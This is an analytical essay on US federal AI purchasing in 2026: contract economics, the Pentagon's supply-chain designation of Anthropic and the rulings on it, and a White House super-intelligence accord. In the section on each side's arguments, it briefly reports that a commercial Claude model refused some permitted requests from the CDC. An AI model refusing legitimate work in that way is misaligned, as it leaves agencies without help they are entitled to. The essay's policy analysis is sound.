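By the end of November 2026 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). At that rate the company takes in $200 million every day and a half. The table compares some actual and imaginary federal purchases with that revenue:

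| Purchase | Amount per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One $200 million agreement, spent in full over two years | $100 million | 0.2% |
| The same agreement, spent in full in one year | $200 million | 0.4% |
| An assistant for two million civilian employees, at an assumed $30 a month each | $720 million | 1.4% |
| All four agreements, if OpenAI held them all and the department spent everything in one year | $800 million | 1.6% |
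| $1 from each of 100 agencies | $100 | Practically zero |

The government's share of OpenAI's revenue has been shrinking. When OpenAI won its $200 million agreement, that amount was 2 percent of its revenue, which was running at about $10 billion a year. Agencies would now have to pay the company $2.5 billion a year to provide even 5 percent of its revenue. In the 1990s, a small government market was one of the main reasons vendors gave up on the higher Orange Book classes.

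The last row of the table is based on GSA's OneGov deals. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1 per agency. Google then charged 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. An agency that stops paying on a $1 order puts no pressure on the developer, and GSA's cap on removal costs, 25 percent of the order, is only 25 cents. But a developer that charges so little must want something other than the money, such as users who will pay later, and an agency can bargain over that.

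Companies that build on other people's models often get much larger contracts than the models' developers do. In 2025 the Army signed an agreement with the software company Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Palantir and resellers such as Carahsoft depend on federal customers far more than OpenAI does. The government therefore has the most power over companies that know relatively little about how the models were trained and tested.

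### What else a federal sale brings

Government approval is valuable to the companies that have it because it takes a long time to win. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Defense Department cleared it to support top-secret projects, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 the company also received the highest levels of cloud security authorization for unclassified work. A developer with these approvals can compete for work that most of its rivals cannot do, and may more easily persuade banks or foreign governments that its product is secure.

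Other buyers may also copy federal terms, as states already do with one another's contracts. If several large customers asked for the same safety report, a developer could write it once and spread the cost across those sales, making the report more worthwhile than one written to meet an unusual federal requirement.

Anthropic told the court that it expected its 2026 revenue to fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if it could no longer do business with federal agencies or defense contractors. That is at least twenty times the $100 million a year that its Pentagon agreement could bring in. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and one partner had already switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic was asking for an injunction, so it had a reason to estimate high, but the government did not rebut the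 figure.

The estimate assumed that defense contractors would have to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, ruled that the Pentagon had no authority to impose such a ban. An agency that follows her ruling can itself refuse to buy a model and can keep it out of certain sensitive systems, which would cost the developer much less.

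### Buying without a full solicitation

An agency can set out safety requirements most thoroughly in a full solicitation, but it can also get AI in quicker ways. The Defense Department signed its 2025 deal with OpenAI as an "other transaction agreement", a contract exempt from most acquisition rules. Congress allows the department to use these agreements for research and prototypes. Officials negotiate the terms directly, and standard contract clauses apply only if the two sides include them. GAO generally reviews only whether the department was entitled to use one.

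Officials could still use a prototype agreement to get safety evidence. If the department chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeds, the department can award a production contract without another competition. Officials could therefore include a safety test in the definition of success. The company would have a strong reason to pass, because a much larger contract would depend on it. Officials would lose this chance to get safety evidence if they defined success only as giving useful answers.

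Agencies can also order through a reseller or an existing platform. The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partners' platforms in March 2025, four months before it signed its own agreement with the company. Ordering this way saves time, but the agency starts with the terms the partner has already negotiated.

Free and nearly free access leaves even less room for requirements. An agency can generally spend up to $15,000 without seeking competing quotes, so it can place a $1 order with very little process. In 2026, Anthropic offered national security customers free help with its Mythos model. The budget office's testing rules for high-impact uses still apply, because they cover how an agency uses AI, regardless of price. But once staff have built their work around a free product, officials will find it harder to reject it over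 a bad test result.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic limited military use from the start. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons act without human control. Such policies are common among AI vendors, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

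In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

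Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. It was hard to reconcile treating the company as a danger to national security with treating it as essential to national security.

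Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. GSA removed Anthropic's models from its USAi platform the same day. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), the designation is more typical for companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments.

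Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gives the history of the Washington case:

| Date in 2026 | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues over the designation and both bans | Anthropic challenges the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
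| 26 March | Lin blocks the government's actions temporarily | – |
| 8 April | – | The judges refuse to suspend the designation during the case |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims | – |
| 25 September | – | The judges uphold the designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

Neither ruling has settled the matter. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full Washington court would probably rehear the other case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, Anthropic had won against the governmentwide ban but lost on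 whether the Pentagon could exclude it under the 2018 law.

Officials also disagreed among themselves. In early September, a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). News reports in April, weeks after Trump's order, had described the NSA and NASA as starting to use Mythos. An agency has less bargaining power when it badly wants a model that only one company sells.

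However, the Pentagon did move most of its own work. Its technology chief said that 90 percent of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 10 September). A buyer that can replace a frontier developer in about six months has considerable leverage, even if its contract is a small part of the developer's revenue.

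### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon argued that the government should decide which lawful military operations to carry out, and that a vendor that set its own restrictions could veto them. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic had wanted the department to call in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

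Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that a company may decline the government's business, but that commanders face uncertainty if a vendor they rely on keeps control over lawful uses. Safeguards can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and its partners to fix this.

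Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The company said that once the Pentagon had installed Claude, it had no control over the model and could not see the Pentagon's prompts or shut the model down. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Its lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy a model that failed to meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

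Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She pointed out that Michael had called the company hostile in a 2 March memo, then written to Amodei two days later that they were "very close" to a deal. She also noted that the government had stopped relying on its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Instead, it now argued that the company might secretly alter a future version.

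The Washington judges concentrated on the wording of the 2018 law, which covers actions that "manipulate" a system or "deny" its operation. The majority decided that neither word required a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons did not matter. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the government could now treat an openly negotiated licence term like sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had said about the threats it had in mind.

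### Terms that remove safeguards

A buyer can use contract terms to remove a vendor's safeguards as well as to demand them. Hegseth's term, like the licence in GSA's March draft, prioritized the government's freedom to use the product. The Pentagon's demand would have ended Anthropic's right to object if the department used Claude for something the company considered unsafe. It would not have changed how Claude behaved, because the two limits existed only in the contract.

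The limit on autonomous warfare was based partly on a safety finding about the product. Amodei told Michael that the company's proposals came from its understanding of how the models behaved and failed. For trusted systems, the vendor supplied this kind of evidence, and the accrediting official decided whether to accept the risk.

The Pentagon could divide the roles in the same way for AI. It could remove the vendor's veto and still require the vendor to report how often its model misidentifies a target, how it behaves when it loses contact with an operator, and which conditions nobody has tested. Hegseth's term concerns what the government may do with a model, so it does not itself prevent officials from asking for this evidence. But the public would have to trust the department to act on bad results that outsiders might never see.

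The government's case against Anthropic also supports requiring more evidence from every vendor. If officials worry that a developer could hide something in a new version, they need tests that might find it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies already tested each new Claude model before use, and Lin found nothing in the government's record to explain why those tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the tests cannot detect a deliberate change by Anthropic, they probably cannot detect one by the vendor that replaces it.

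The Washington ruling may make vendors less candid. It concerned a company that enforced limits on its product, so a company that only reports a poor test result should be in a different position. A cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to say as little as possible about uses it considers unsafe. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. An agency that wants honest safety reports could reduce this risk by promising in the contract not to penalize a vendor for promptly disclosing a weakness.

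### The September 2026 order and accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) and released an agreement with the leaders of six technology companies. The order mostly changes terminology. Agencies must use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, but do not have to revise existing contracts. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could affect which products AI purchasing laws cover.

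The companies' agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has more to do with safety. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord*, describes four layers of controls that each company undertook to set up:

- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff have corrected any problems
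- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the safeguards
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the findings and makes sure the company acts on them

As Edwards describes them, neither the order nor the accord makes federal purchases depend on these commitments. A company that broke its promise would embarrass the White House and itself, but would not lose a contract for that reason alone. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

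An agency could still use the accord by requiring every bidder to submit its latest outside audit, with a list of the problems the auditor found and the date the company fixed each one. The six signatories would have little reason to object, since they have already agreed to audits. The agency would have to accept an equivalent review from other bidders to avoid favouring companies that signed an agreement with the president.

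### Should purchasing do the work of regulation?

Supporters of using purchasing for safety argue that it is the quickest lawful method. GSA went from its first draft clause to a mandatory one in about seven months, while bills on AI auditing made little progress in Congress. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI vendor but ruled that it could not punish Anthropic for its speech. An agency that declines to buy a model without a safety report therefore has a much stronger legal position than one that tries to stop other companies from buying the model.

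Others think purchasing should not replace legislation. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a competitor can accept terms that another company refuses. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If Anthropic is right that surveillance law has not kept up with AI, Congress could set a limit that applies to every vendor and every agency. A contract term is also easier to reverse than a statute, as Hegseth showed with his January memo.

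Buyers also tend to look after their own interests. A benefits agency has a strong reason to find out whether an attacker could hijack its AI agent, but much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. Purchasing is likely to produce better evidence about hijacking than about biological weapons unless a central body requires and funds both kinds of tests.

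The government has stronger powers than purchasing when it believes a model threatens the public. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut off access to them. The technology writer Mike Masnick reported that a successful jailbreak had prompted the controls. They affected customers far beyond the government, and did so faster than any purchasing condition could have. Masnick criticized the decision. It gave the company little chance to plan, whereas a buyer can publish its requirements months in advance.

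A third group worries that any conditions will slow the government's adoption of AI or become a political weapon. Contractors' complaints about the cost of GSA's clause support the first worry. The second is harder to dismiss after Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" while banning its products. Several trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared the government would treat them the same way, without any findings or process.

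The precautions that help an agency defend a test against protests also limit this danger, although an official could still choose a test that a disfavoured company was likely to fail. A vague requirement that a vendor be "trustworthy" would leave much more room for abuse. Even a precise test offers less protection in national security purchases, where judges may defer to the government and keep the evidence secret. It would be better to start with civilian agencies, where companies and the public could see the test and challenge it.
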